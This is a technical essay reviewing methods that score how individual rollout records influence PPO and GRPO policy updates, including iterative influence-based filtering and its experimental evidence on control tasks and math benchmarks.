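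There is also a simple approximation. If the mean is recomputed but the standard deviation and the divisor stay fixed, the first-order effect of a response's weight is proportional to

$$\hat A_i\,(u_i - \bar u)$$

where $\bar u$ is the group's average. This is the plain score with the group average subtracted from $u_i$.

Suppose the target is the log-probability of a flattering reply, and the four responses have made-up $u$ values of 1, 3, 2 and 1. Every column below divides by four, so the columns differ only in how they treat the advantages.

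| Response | Reward | $u_i$ | Fixed advantages | Centered score | Recomputed advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.43 | −0.32 | −0.43 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | −0.43 | −0.18 | −0.26 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | −0.29 | −0.04 | −0.08 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | −0.14 | +0.11 | +0.10 |

The group's total effect on flattery is −0.43, because the success is less flattering than the average failure. The plain score gives the success +0.43, which wrongly implies that it made the model more flattering. Removing the success and recomputing the advantages eliminates the group's effect on flattery, so the success's effect by that measure is −0.43. The centered score gets all four signs right here but understates the success's effect, because it is a first-order estimate and deleting the success moves the group mean further than that estimate implies.

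Centering helps because the advantages in a group sum to zero, so adding the same amount to every $u_i$ changes the plain scores but not the group's update. Responses to one prompt share a topic and often a format, so their $u_i$ probably have some part in common. Nautiyal also subtracts the group average from each response's gradient before comparing it with a behavior target.

The plain score is right for a developer who plans to drop responses and keep the stored advantages. Recomputing the advantages seems closer to what people mean when they ask which response caused a change. Neither version accounts for the policy sampling a different fourth response, which is what would have happened in training.

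### When to score the whole group

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that GRPO's policy gradient is a U-statistic, which is an average of some function over pairs of data points. If one leaves out the division by the standard deviation and compares each response with the mean of the others, the group's gradient is

$$\frac{1}{G(G-1)}\sum_{i<j}(r_i-r_j)(v_i-v_j)$$

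Each pair pushes the policy towards the response with the higher reward and away from the other. Of the six pairs in the group of four, only the three that include the success have different rewards. Deleting the success removes all three, while deleting a failure removes one. Each pair's contribution depends on both responses, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them.

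Standard GRPO includes a response's own reward in the group mean. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that this multiplies the expected gradient by $(G-1)/G$, or 3/4 for a group of four. The factor is harmless when all groups are the same size. If filtering leaves groups of different sizes and their means are recomputed, the factor gives smaller groups slightly less weight.

The loss is still a sum of separate terms for each prompt. *GUPO* (2026) writes the minibatch gradient as an average of group gradients and finds that in some minibatches, some of these point in opposing directions. Removing a whole group leaves the other groups' advantages unchanged, unless the code also normalizes advantages across the batch. The group's score is the sum of its responses' scores, and centering doesn't change that sum. For a group with a single success, I expect the group score to be more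 informative than four separate scores, but it doesn't show which response mattered.

If all the rewards in a group are equal, every response scores zero whether or not the advantages are recomputed. Removing such a group can still change the update because, as *Selective Rollout* (2026) points out, the loss divides by the total number of trajectories. If half of them have zero advantage, the gradient is half as long as it would be without them. The paper's method stops some groups early when their rollouts look too similar. On a set of text-based household tasks, this cut the share of zero-advantage trajectories from about 40% to 28% and made the gradient 1.16 times as long, close to the 1.2 expected from the smaller share alone.

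### Response length and the target

GRPO divides the sum of each response's token gradients by the response's length (*Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, 2026). Each token of a flattering sentence therefore gets ten times as much weight in a 50-token response as in a 500-token one. If the code instead divides by the number of tokens in the whole batch, removing a long response increases the weight of all the others.

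The target should be averaged over response length, as GRPO's loss is. Hu and colleagues use a target for language models that sums log-probabilities over a response's tokens. With GRPO's loss, that target would give long responses extra weight in the reference direction, and the score at the start of the round would no longer equal $g_i \cdot \bar g$. Nautiyal avoids a mismatch with the training loss by using the same length-normalized function to compute each response's gradient.

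There are three common choices of target. The batch's own gradient needs no extra data, but it can't detect harm that most of the batch shares. A behavior's log-probability, as in the flattery example, can find responses that promote a particular habit, but the developer has to know what to look for. Held-out reward needs extra data, but the developer doesn't have to choose a behavior in advance. *GradAlign* (2026) uses this target. It samples responses to a separate set of validation problems and averages their GRPO gradients. In each round it then ranks candidate training problems by the cosine similarity between their gradients and this average, and trains on the top ones. A validation set can correct for an unrepresentative training batch, but it won't expose a flawed reward if the same reward scores the validation responses.

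GradAlign scores whole problems, so it doesn't need a way to remove a single response. *LearnAlign* (2025) also selects problems by gradient alignment, but does so before the main training run. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 1,000 selected problems scored 77.5%, compared with 77.0% when trained on the full set. This is good evidence that a small subset can be enough, but it provides little information about which rollouts mattered in any particular round.

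### Dropping responses by gradient agreement

*Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to using Hu and colleagues' score inside GRPO. Its method, Dynamic Trajectory Valuation (DTV), scores each response by the inner product of its policy gradient with the average gradient of its group, rather than of the whole buffer, and drops responses with negative scores before the update. DTV doesn't recompute advantages after dropping responses, so it uses the fixed-advantage meaning throughout. It leaves the drift penalty out of the score, although dropping a response also removes its share of the penalty.

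For the group of four, a failure's score is proportional to $v_i \cdot (\bar v_F - v_1)$. DTV therefore drops a failure if its gradient aligns better with the success's gradient than with the average failure gradient. This seems sensible, because making a near-miss less likely would also make much of what the correct response did less likely.

Jia and colleagues also test a leave-one-out version, DTV-Loo, which compares each response with the average of the others in its group. This removes the part of the score that comes from a response agreeing with itself. In GRPO it has a side effect, which follows from their definition although they don't derive it. Since the advantages sum to zero, the other responses' advantages sum to $-\hat A_i$. If every pair of raw gradients $v_i$, $v_j$ in the group has the same inner product $c$, response $i$ scores

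$$-\frac{\hat A_i^2\, c}{G-1}$$

When $c$ is positive, every response with a nonzero advantage gets a negative score, and the one with the largest advantage gets the lowest. In the group of four, the success gets a score of $-c$ and each failure gets $-c/9$.

Real gradients won't be this uniform, but responses to the same prompt seem to share directions. *SALT* (2026) finds that per-response gradients in GRPO-style training concentrate in a shared subspace, and that the signed updates often oppose the group's mean and cancel. Jia and colleagues needed a rule for groups in which every score was negative. On GSM8K, DTV-Loo restores the highest-scoring response in such a group, which would be a failed response in the uniform case. They had no such rule for the AIME competition problems, so a group could lose all its responses.

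The GSM8K experiment trained a 1-billion-parameter model for 691 updates, with four responses to each of four prompts per update. Each method ran with five random seeds. The corrupted condition reversed the order of the rewards in about 20% of the groups.

| Method | Accuracy, clean rewards | Accuracy, corrupted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.2% | 47.2% |
| Standard GRPO | 48.3% | 47.3% |
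| Drop 5% at random | 52.1% | 41.0% |
| Drop 10% at random | 45.1% | 51.3% |
| GradAlign | 48.8% | 47.8% |
| LearnAlign | 50.1% | 48.6% |
| DTV | 54.8% | 54.1% |
| DTV-Loo | 54.2% | 52.3% |

Encouragingly, DTV's results varied by only about one percentage point between seeds. But standard GRPO barely improved on the starting model, and random removal helped in some conditions and hurt in others, with a standard deviation as high as 20 points. The baseline training was probably unstable or poorly tuned, so some of DTV's advantage may come from taking smaller or safer steps rather than from choosing the right responses. The GradAlign and LearnAlign figures come from Jia and colleagues' reimplementations.

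On 30 AIME problems with 16 answers each, the share of correct answers was 10.6% after standard GRPO, 9.2% after DTV and 13.3% after DTV-Loo. The gap between DTV-Loo and standard GRPO is 13 answers out of 480, and each method had only one training run, so I don't put much weight on it. Scoring also lengthened training from 120–144 hours to 168–192 hours. Jia and colleagues compare the trained policies but don't test whether a response's score predicts the effect of removing that response.

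Some methods choose responses by reward or advantage, without gradient scores. *Learn from the Gap* (2026) prunes responses whose advantages are near zero or match another response's. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) keeps all the correct responses to a hard problem and only some of the incorrect ones. In its analysis, the $c$ correct and $m$ incorrect responses kept are treated as the group, and the squared length of the gradient scales with $cm/(c+m)^2$. Keeping one success and one failure from the group of four raises this factor from 3/16 to 1/4. The advantages become +1 and −1, so this corresponds to removal with recomputed advantages.

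### Does the PPO framework carry over?

Hu and colleagues expected their framework to extend to GRPO "provided the attribution entity and per-sample gradients are well-defined". Once the advantages are fixed, the per-sample gradient is well defined because each response contributes $\hat A_i v_i$. The code can then compute the same inner products as before, and the plain score still divides the update's first-order change among the responses.

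The attribution entity is harder to define under GRPO because a response includes its reward, which also changes the other responses' gradients. PPO has a weaker form of this problem, since a step's advantage depends on later rewards in the same episode and some implementations rescale advantages across the batch. In GRPO, one response's reward can determine whether the group contributes anything. Hu and colleagues' condition therefore holds for whole groups, but it holds for single responses only if "removing" one leaves the other responses' advantages unchanged.

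## Evidence from inside a single round

Hu and colleagues tested their score on PPO in control tasks, where deleting one record leaves the other stored advantages unchanged, so the difficulty with GRPO groups hardly arises. Two of their experiments examined the low-scoring and high-scoring records from an ordinary training run. A third deleted the low-scoring records from a round, repeated the round without them and measured how well the resulting policy performed.

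### What the lowest-scoring records have in common

FrozenLake is a game on a 4-by-4 grid. The agent moves one square at a time, earns a reward of 1 only for reaching the goal, and loses if it steps into a hole. Hu and colleagues scored the 2,048 records of round 5 against the return target. The 100 lowest-scoring records included poor moves with high positive advantages and good moves with negative advantages, which pushed the policy away from the goal. Rounds 2 and 10 showed the same pattern.

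Their second example is MiniGrid, where the agent has to cross an empty room to a goal while seeing only a small area around itself. In the records they picked from the bottom 20 of round 5, the agent moves away from the goal, yet the advantage is positive.

A good move can get a negative advantage even when the code is correct. Later TD errors count towards a step's advantage, shrunk by $\gamma\lambda$ for each step in between, which with these settings is 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94. If the agent makes a good move and walks into a hole three steps later, about 83% of the error from the fall counts towards the good move's advantage, even though the same move from the same square may lead to the goal in another episode. The critic adds errors of its own. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018) found that the value networks in such algorithms predict the true value function poorly,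 although they still make the gradient somewhat less noisy than using no baseline.

### Checking the advantages against observed rewards

To judge whether an advantage was wrong, Hu and colleagues needed an estimate that doesn't rely on the critic. They used a Monte Carlo estimate, an average over many observed outcomes:

$$\bar A(s,a) = \bar Q(s,a) - \bar V(s)$$

Here $\bar Q(s,a)$ is the average discounted reward that followed when the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, and $\bar V(s)$ is the average that followed state $s$ whatever the agent did there. In small environments, both averages come from the rollout buffer. FrozenLake's grid has 11 squares from which the agent can still move, and four possible moves, so the 2,048 records cover at most 44 combinations, or about 47 records per combination on average, though the agent visits some squares much more than others.

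This works only where the same situations recur. In a large or continuous environment, it would require resetting the simulator to each recorded state and running many new episodes from there, which Hu and colleagues consider generally infeasible. *Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) faces the same limit with simulated robots, and instead compares advantage estimates with 1,000-step rollouts as a rough diagnostic. The numerical evidence on wrong advantages therefore comes only from FrozenLake, and MiniGrid provides a few illustrations.

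In FrozenLake, a significant share of the bottom records had an advantage estimate $\hat A$ with the opposite sign to $\bar A$. The same records also had large errors, measured as $|\bar A - \hat A|$. Hu and colleagues also found that the product $\bar A \cdot \hat A$, which is positive when the two estimates agree in sign, fell down the ranking from the highest-scoring record to the lowest.

In this last result, the product rises with the influence score. The paper's text describes the correlation between them as strongly negative, which would mean that records with wrong advantages were the helpful ones. But according to the plot's caption, the negative correlation is with a record's rank, counted down from the top.

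The size of the errors adds less evidence than it seems to. The gap between two numbers with opposite signs is the sum of their sizes, so any record with a large advantage of the wrong sign also has a large error.

### How much of this follows from the score itself

At the start of a round, a record's return score is the inner product of its gradient with the batch average $\bar g$. Two records with the same state and action then differ only in their advantages, so the score splits into two factors:

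$$I_i = \hat A_i\; c(s_i,a_i), \qquad c(s,a) = \nabla \log \pi_{\theta_k}(a \mid s)\cdot \bar g$$

The factor $c(s,a)$ is positive if a small step along the buffer's average gradient makes action $a$ more likely in state $s$, and negative if it makes the action less likely. A record therefore gets a negative score exactly when its advantage disagrees in sign with $c$. (This split is not Hu and colleagues' own. It holds exactly at the start of the round, and only roughly for scores summed over all the steps.)

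Suppose a buffer holds ten records of the same good move from the same square. In seven episodes the agent went on to reach the goal, and the move got an advantage of +1. In the other three it fell into a hole, and the move got −1. On average, the records push the policy toward the move, so the seven score positive and the three score negative. The Monte Carlo estimate for the move is also positive because it averages over the same ten episodes, so the three negative records show a sign mismatch with it, as in the experiment.

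A record can rank at the bottom only if it conflicts with the rest of the buffer. Whether it is also wrong depends on whether the rest of the buffer is right, which the Monte Carlo comparison tests. In FrozenLake, the average push mostly matched the observed rewards on which moves were good. If the critic had misjudged most records in the same direction, the correct records would have ranked at the bottom, and the comparison would have shown this.

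Comparing $\hat A$ with $\bar A$ can't reveal a flawed reward, because both are computed from the same rewards. In FrozenLake, the reward is the goal of the game, but if a chatbot's reward model overrated flattery, a Monte Carlo estimate would overrate it too. The FrozenLake result is best read as evidence that the score finds records whose advantages are inaccurate under the given reward, at least when each situation recurs many times in the buffer.

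### Following one action through training

The return target explains why a policy improves. To explain a single behavior, Hu and colleagues used the action target, which is the log-probability of one action in one state. Their example came from Highway, a driving simulation that rewards speed and penalizes collisions. They studied the choice of the "slower" action when close behind another car, which became more probable throughout training. In each round, they looked at the top records, which push that probability up the most.

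Hu and colleagues describe three phases. At first, the top records were those in which the agent slowed down and got a positive advantage, or did something else and got a negative one, largely regardless of the traffic situation. Later, the top records still showed this pairing of action and advantage, but mostly came from situations that resembled the target, with the agent tailing another car. As training approached convergence, most scores settled near zero and were dominated by noise, and the top records showed less structure, though the pairing persisted. Hu and colleagues saw the same sequence in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing a two-jointed arm up to a given height.

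At the start of a round, the action score for target action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$I_i = \hat A_i\;\big(\nabla \log \pi_{\theta_k}(a \mid s)\cdot \nabla \log \pi_{\theta_k}(a_i \mid s_i)\big)$$

The term in brackets measures how far a push on the recorded action carries over to the target decision. This suggests an explanation for the first two phases. While the network still responds to all traffic situations in much the same way, a push in any state carries over to the target state, so only the action and its advantage matter. Once the network responds to situations differently, a push carries over mainly from states that it treats like the target.

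The formula also explains most of the pairing of action and advantage. The pairing was unavoidable in the earlier toy case with one state and two actions, but it can fail in Highway, which has five actions. Suppose the policy takes one action with probability 0.9 and each of the other four with probability 0.025. A record of a rare action with a positive advantage lowers mostly the favorite's probability and, to first order in the policy's five output logits, raises the log-probability of the other rare actions too. If "slower" is one of the rare actions, a record of a different rare action with a positive advantage could therefore be among its top records. Hu and colleagues mostly saw the simple pairing in these runs, but the algebra doesn't guarantee it.

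The third phase is expected near convergence. When the policy already takes the target action almost every time, the gradient of that action's log-probability is close to zero, and so is every score. The records can still be ranked, so a developer who looked only at the top ten from a late round, without checking how large their scores were, could mistake noise for the origin of the behavior.

### Measuring the clustering

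To put a number on the second phase, Hu and colleagues built a graph for each round. Its nodes are the records with positive scores. The weight $w_{ij}$ on the link between two records is large when their states are similar and decays with the distance between them. They kept only each record's nearest neighbors, and report that varying the number from 20 to 100 made little difference. They then divided every score by the largest score in the round. With $x_i$ for the result and $W$ for the sum of all the link weights, their measure is

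$$\text{roughness} = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{\text{links}} w_{ij}\,(x_i - x_j)^2$$

The roughness is a weighted average of squared score differences between pairs of records, with the most weight on similar pairs. It is low when similar records have similar scores. For example, suppose records A and B are alike (weight 0.9) and C differs from both (weight 0.1 for each pair). If A, B and C score 1, 0.9 and 0.1, the roughness is 0.14. If B and C swap scores, A and B have very different scores despite being alike, and the roughness rises to 0.72.

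In both Highway and Acrobot, roughness was high in the first phase, fell sharply in the second, and stayed low with small fluctuations in the third. This fits the description of the phases, but two features of the measure weaken it as evidence.

One concern is how Hu and colleagues measured the similarity between records. They computed distances from embeddings, the internal vectors with which a network represents its input, taken from the network at the end of PPO training. Using one fixed set of embeddings makes different rounds comparable, and an untrained network's embeddings would be of little use. But the finished network already slows down behind other cars, so its embeddings may group states by how its policy treats them. The scores come from the current network's gradients, and the current network becomes more like the finished one as training goes on. Roughness could fall for that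 reason alone, whether or not the groups match what a person would call similar traffic. Hand-made features, such as the distance to the car in front, would give a more independent test.

The other is the division by the largest score. If one record has an extreme score, the division leaves all the others close to zero, so roughness is low even if the remaining scores are scattered at random. Comparing the measured roughness with that of the same scores shuffled among the records would separate clustering from this effect.

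This experiment does not alter any records. The scores estimate how each record moved the target, but the claim that the car learned to slow down from other tailing situations is based on what the top records have in common. A direct test would be to delete those records from a round in the second phase and check whether the probability of slowing down rises less. Hu and colleagues ran a deletion experiment, but with the return target.

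### Removing the bottom records and repeating the round

Hu and colleagues started from an ordinary PPO run. In round $k$, they deleted every record with a negative return score, went back to the parameters $\theta_k$ and trained on the remaining records. They then compared the resulting policy's test return with that of the policy trained on the full buffer. Test return is the average total reward over new episodes, 1,000 in most tasks and 100 in Highway. They used three random seeds. Each round started from the unfiltered run's parameters, so gains from one round did not carry into the next.

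Their main text describes the improvement as consistent across training and environments, but the fuller results from four environments are a little less uniform. Removing the negative-score records mostly raised the return, and removing a similar number at random mostly lowered it.

The comparison with random removal matters because a smaller buffer means fewer gradient steps, which could help or hurt on its own. To first order, random removal should hurt, because the scores in a buffer have a positive total and deleting a random 20% of the records removes 20% of that total on average. Deleting only the negative scores always raises the total, so the predicted gain goes up by construction, even when the buffer is misleading. The evidence therefore comes from the measured return, which shows that in most rounds the records with negative scores, taken together, were holding the policy back.

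Even with random removal as a control, some of the gain from filtering may come simply from moving farther in the direction of the unfiltered update. In the example of the ten records, the three negative ones partly cancel the seven positive ones, so the full buffer pushes the move up by 7 − 3 = 4 units. Removing the three gives a push of 7 units, which is 75% larger but in the same direction. In a real buffer, filtering also changes the direction, because records of different moves affect the same parameters. Repeating the unfiltered round with a higher learning rate would show how much of the gain comes from the larger step.

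Hu and colleagues give a similar explanation. They say that filtering purifies the learning signal and so amplifies the improvement PPO makes. In their slides, they describe the batch's gradient as "a single aggregated gradient that measures progress".

That gradient can be misleading when PPO isn't making progress. In Highway, the ordinary run's return dipped at round 9, and filtering that round made the result worse. Hu and colleagues explain that the attribution signal can become unreliable when PPO fails to improve, and argue that filtering still helps over a full run as long as the overall trend is upward. Their explanation is consistent with the batch-average identity, since the filter deletes the records that oppose the average push even when that push is wrong. But a single round is weak evidence for any particular cause. The experiment also doesn't compare the predicted change in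 the return target with the actual change, so when a filtered round does badly, the test return alone can't show whether the scores failed to predict the target or the target failed to track the return.

### Sets, single records and later rounds

Removing all the negative-score records together tests their combined effect but doesn't show which records mattered. One-round scores add up across records, but the effects of removing records don't necessarily. Influence functions have the same limitation. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) describes how they predict a set's effect by summing its members' influences, and *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) traces this additivity to the first-order approximation.

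If deleting 500 records raises the return, perhaps 50 of them did all the harm and the other 450 made no difference. Some of the 500 may even have been useful.

Individual scores could be tested in an environment as small as FrozenLake. The gradient steps of one round take about two seconds there, so repeating the round once for each of the 2,048 records would take a little over an hour. Noise between episodes would hide one record's effect on the test return, but one could compute the change in the return target on the fixed buffer. Using the same minibatch order each time, one could then rank the records by their actual effects and compare that ranking with the scores. Hu and colleagues didn't run this test, so it remains unknown how well a score predicts its record's effect within a PPO round.

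Neither design measures effects beyond the round either. The test return comes from the policy at the end of round $k$, before that policy has collected any new data. Suppose the deleted records are mostly good moves that happened to end in a fall. The critic also trains on the filtered buffer, which underrepresents the policy's falls, so it may overestimate returns. If the policy and the critic are separate networks, this error doesn't affect the policy tested at the end of the round and would first show up in the advantages of round $k+1$.

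Liu and colleagues measured a bias of this kind in LunarLander by removing samples and tracking the effect on the target over several rounds of training. Compared with these multi-round effects, one-round attribution tended to overrate samples from late in an episode. A filter based on one-round scores would therefore keep some late steps that harm the policy a few rounds later.

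## Evidence from whole training runs in control tasks

Deleting the bottom records from one round mostly raised the return of the resulting policy. Hu and colleagues tested whether such gains add up over an entire run, in which each filtered round produces the policy that collects the next buffer. They ran an algorithm called iterative influence-based filtering (IIF) on six control tasks.

### How IIF works

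IIF adds a filtering stage to each round of PPO, between collecting rollouts and updating the policy. A round goes as follows:

1. The current policy, with parameters $\theta_k$, fills a buffer with 2,048 records, and the code computes their advantages as usual.
2. The code computes the gradient of the return target over the same buffer and gives every record its one-round score, using only the gradients at $\theta_k$.
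3. It ranks the records with negative scores and deletes the lowest-scoring fraction $p$ of them.
4. PPO trains on the remaining records, again for ten passes.
5. The resulting policy collects the next buffer.

Hu and colleagues explain in their slides that $p$ is a fraction of the negative-score records, not of the whole buffer. If 1,000 of the 2,048 records have negative scores, setting $p = 12.5\%$ deletes the lowest-scoring 125, about 6% of the buffer, and setting $p = 100\%$ deletes all 1,000.

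IIF uses the buffer as its validation set, so it needs no extra environment steps. It filters the buffer in every round and deletes the same fraction of the data with negative scores even near convergence, when the scores are mostly noise.

### Six tasks and two baselines

The tasks are FrozenLake, MiniGrid, Acrobot, Highway, LunarLander and BipedalWalker. FrozenLake and MiniGrid give a reward only for reaching the goal, while the other four give feedback at every step. In LunarLander, the agent earns 100 points for landing safely and loses 100 for crashing, with smaller rewards and penalties along the way. In BipedalWalker, it earns reward for moving forward over rough ground and loses 100 points if it falls.

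Training lasted 40 rounds on MiniGrid, 50 on FrozenLake and Acrobot, 100 on Highway and 150 on LunarLander. Hu and colleagues list 1,000 rounds for BipedalWalker, but its 1,024,000 steps would fill only 500 buffers of 2,048. They measured test return after every round and ran each method with three random seeds.

The baselines were standard PPO and random filtering of a similar number of records.

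To measure the savings, Hu and colleagues asked how many rounds each method needed to reach a given return. Let $m_{\text{std}}(v)$ be the first round in which standard PPO reaches a return of at least $v$, and $m_{\text{IIF}}(v)$ the same for IIF. The reduction at $v$ is

$$1 - \frac{m_{\text{IIF}}(v)}{m_{\text{std}}(v)}$$

They report the average reduction across each new high in standard PPO's return, and the reduction at its best return. Suppose standard PPO scores 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 over five rounds, and IIF scores 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.9. Standard PPO sets new highs in rounds 1, 2, 4 and 5, and IIF first matches them in rounds 1, 2, 3 and 4. The reductions in rounds are 0, 0, 25% and 20%, so the average is about 11% and the reduction at the peak is 20%.

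Every round collects the same number of steps, so fewer rounds also means less experience. But the measure counts only the first time a run reaches a level, so a run that swings widely between rounds can reach a high return early, fall back, and still get full credit.

### Rounds and time saved

Hu and colleagues report that IIF saved 20–67% of the rounds, depending on the task. IIF's final return was also higher than standard PPO's in almost every task, and random filtering did clearly worse than standard PPO. An online summary of their paper lists the rounds saved for each task. The time savings below come from the timings in the paper itself.

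| Task | $p$ | Rounds saved, average | Rounds saved at the peak | Time saved in reaching the peak | Time saved over equal rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 50% | 34.0% | 19.2% | 31.3% | 12.5% |
| Acrobot | 50% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 55.2% | 12.3% |
| MiniGrid | 12.5% | 65.8% | 61.7% | 71.6% | 3.5% |
| Highway | 50% | 37.7% | 55.1% | 59.9% | 8.2% |
| LunarLander | 12.5% | 26.0% | 39.7% | 44.1% | 3.1% |
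| BipedalWalker | 6.25% | 31.0% | 26.2% | 29.2% | 2.1% |

IIF saved rounds in all six tasks, which is encouraging because the tasks differ so much. The saving at the peak depends on a single high point of the standard run, so the average saving is probably the steadier measure.

The last column compares runs of the same length. Scoring takes little time, less than is saved by training on fewer records. In FrozenLake, filtering cut the time for a round's gradient steps from 2.01 seconds to 1.51. Over a whole run, filtering saves between 2% and 13% of the time. Most of the larger savings in the previous column therefore come from needing fewer rounds.

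The runtime figures are less reliable than the round counts. Hu and colleagues write that IIF reduced runtime by 29–67%, but their timing table gives 71.6% for MiniGrid, and the online summary gives 69.1%. The table's percentages compare the time IIF took to reach standard PPO's best return with the time standard PPO took for its whole run, which favors IIF whenever standard PPO peaked before the last round. The MiniGrid figures suggest a peak between rounds 31 and 36 of 40, so the 71.6% is probably a few points too high.

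Some of the timings are also inconsistent. In Acrobot, standard PPO's gradient steps took 2.02 seconds per round, or 101 seconds over 50 rounds, but the table lists 79.87 seconds for the whole run. FrozenLake, Highway and BipedalWalker have the same problem. The two sets of timings may come from different runs or conditions.

### How many records to delete

Hu and colleagues tried five values of $p$, halving it each time from 100% to 6.25%. For four tasks and four of these values, they report the average saving in rounds, with the spread over three runs:

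| $p$ | FrozenLake | Acrobot | MiniGrid | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 23.5% ± 3.1% | 29.2% ± 0.8% | 67.5% ± 5.1% | 28.2% ± 1.3% |
| 25% | 30.5% ± 3.3% | 35.1% ± 0.6% | 60.3% ± 10.6% | 22.7% ± 5.6% |
| 50% | 33.7% ± 3.4% | 36.7% ± 6.5% | 67.0% ± 5.3% | 10.2% ± 6.5% |
| 100% | 32.7% ± 1.7% | 35.0% ± 0.5% | 75.4% ± 3.6% | 8.9% ± 2.0% |

They conclude that deleting every negative-score record ($p = 100\%$) is suboptimal because it led to lower final returns, slower learning and less stable training. The table supports the claim of slower learning only in LunarLander, where the saving falls from 28.2% to 8.9%. Deleting all of these records did about as well as deleting half in FrozenLake and Acrobot, and it gave the largest saving in MiniGrid. In those tasks, the case against $p = 100\%$ has to rest on the final returns and the instability.

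Hu and colleagues' explanation is that the effects of deleting records aren't additive, so deleting some negative records can help while deleting all of them doesn't. For example, the earlier toy target $-(\theta-1)^2$ is highest at $\theta = 1$, and the parameter again starts at 0. The helpful records push the parameter up by 1.6 in total, and four other records each push it down by 0.3. With the full buffer, the parameter ends at 0.4 and the target is −0.36.

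| Negative records deleted | Final parameter | Target | Gain predicted by the scores | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | −0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.7 | −0.09 | 0.6 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 1.3 | −0.09 | 1.8 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 1.6 | −0.36 | 2.4 | 0 |

Each of the four records has a score of −0.6, because the target's slope at the start is 2. All four scores are correct about the direction at the start, but once two of the records are removed, the other two keep the parameter from overshooting, so a filter that deletes all four does no better than standard training.

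Gentle filtering may work better for reasons other than non-additivity. Scores just below zero are the most likely to have the wrong sign, and a small $p$ keeps those records in the buffer. A small $p$ also leaves more data for the critic, which trains on the same filtered buffer. Hu and colleagues' experiments don't separate these explanations.

### Choosing $p$ after seeing the results

For the main comparison, Hu and colleagues used the value of $p$ that worked best in each task, which was 50% for FrozenLake, Acrobot and Highway, 12.5% for MiniGrid and LunarLander, and 6.25% for BipedalWalker. They chose these values from the test returns of the same kind of runs that they report. This biases the results upwards, because even if all five settings were equally good, the best of the five would by luck look better than it is.

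If the savings vary by about 5 percentage points between runs, the average of three runs has a standard error of about 3 points. This bias would then make the best of five equally good settings look about 3.4 points too good, which is small next to savings of 26–66%. Almost every value of $p$ also beat standard PPO. Fixing $p$ at 12.5% in advance would have saved between 23.5% and 67.5% of the rounds in the four tasks of the table. The choice of $p$ therefore can't account for the basic finding that filtering speeds up training in these tasks.

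Anyone using IIF on a new task has to choose the filtering percentage $p$. Hu and colleagues suggest strong filtering for simple tasks, where many records are redundant, and gentle filtering for complex ones. But a developer who judged LunarLander to be simple and used 50% would have saved 10% of the rounds instead of 28%. Trying several values of $p$ requires several full training runs, and the reported savings don't account for those runs.

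Three seeds are also few for reinforcement learning, where results can vary widely between runs. In BipedalWalker, the average saving was 31.0% with a spread of 8.7 points. The tasks are small, too. Hu and colleagues note that online reinforcement learning often needs millions of interactions, but their longest task has about one million steps and their shortest about 82,000. Outside MiniGrid, which has image inputs, the networks have two hidden layers of 64 units. IIF might save more in larger tasks, where training is less efficient, but it might save less if the right value of $p$ keeps shrinking as tasks get harder.

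### Simpler rules

Computing gradients for every record is worth the trouble only if cheaper rules don't work as well. Hu and colleagues tested two kinds.

The first kind deletes only records whose advantage $\hat A$ and Monte Carlo estimate $\bar A$ have opposite signs, a mismatch that was common among FrozenLake's bottom records. One version deletes a fraction $p$ of these records, starting with those that have the largest error $|\bar A - \hat A|$. The other starts with those that have the most negative product $\bar A \cdot \hat A$.

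In FrozenLake, both versions closely matched IIF's learning curve and final return. In MiniGrid, both did worse than standard PPO. Hu and colleagues suggest that the Monte Carlo estimates may have been too noisy in MiniGrid, because few situations recur in the buffer. They also suggest that the influence score may capture harmful properties that a comparison of advantages misses.

A rough count supports the noise explanation. The agent in this MiniGrid room can stand on 35 squares besides the goal, face in four directions and choose among seven actions, giving 980 combinations. A buffer of 2,048 records has about two per combination, compared with about 47 in FrozenLake. If the agent visits a state only once, the average reward after the state equals the average reward after the action, so $\bar A$ is exactly zero and the rule can't show whether the record is misleading.

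This makes the comparison weaker evidence for gradient scores than it first appears. In FrozenLake, where the Monte Carlo estimates are good, the gradients added little. In MiniGrid, the rule used poor estimates, so its failure doesn't show that accurate advantages would have been insufficient. Resetting the simulator to each recorded state would give better estimates, and the room is small enough that this would be feasible as a one-off experiment.

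The other rule uses the temporal-difference (TD) error $\delta_t$, from which PPO builds its advantages. It is based on prioritized experience replay, which helps algorithms that learn repeatedly from a large store of past experience to learn faster by replaying records with large errors more often. Hu and colleagues ranked the records in PPO's buffer by the absolute size of their TD error and sampled the record at rank $r$ with probability proportional to $1/r^{0.6}$. The top record is about 16 times as likely to appear in a given draw as the one at rank 100. This rule only reweights records, whereas IIF deletes some of them.

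The TD-error method nearly matched IIF in FrozenLake. In LunarLander, it learned more slowly than standard PPO, and its results varied more between runs. Hu and colleagues point out that a TD error mixes real surprises with the critic's errors, and that this noise is worse in PPO's small, fresh buffer than in a large store of past experience.

The TD rule also ignores the sign of the error and the record's effect on the policy. If the critic badly overrates a state, a good action there gets a large negative TD error. That record pushes the policy away from the good action, and the TD rule trains on it more often. IIF would tend to delete this record if the rest of the buffer pushes the policy toward the action.

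IIF was therefore the only one of these methods that worked in both the simple and the harder tasks. But Hu and colleagues ran each rule in only two tasks, one of which was always FrozenLake. IIF also had a tuned setting, while the other rules may not have been tuned as carefully.

### Why better returns don't show that the scores are accurate

A whole training run is a poor test of whether the scores are accurate. After the first filtered round, IIF and standard PPO collect different buffers, so any later difference in return combines the effects of the latest deletions and all the earlier ones. A filter can also speed up training by changing the updates in a useful way, even if it ranks the records incorrectly.

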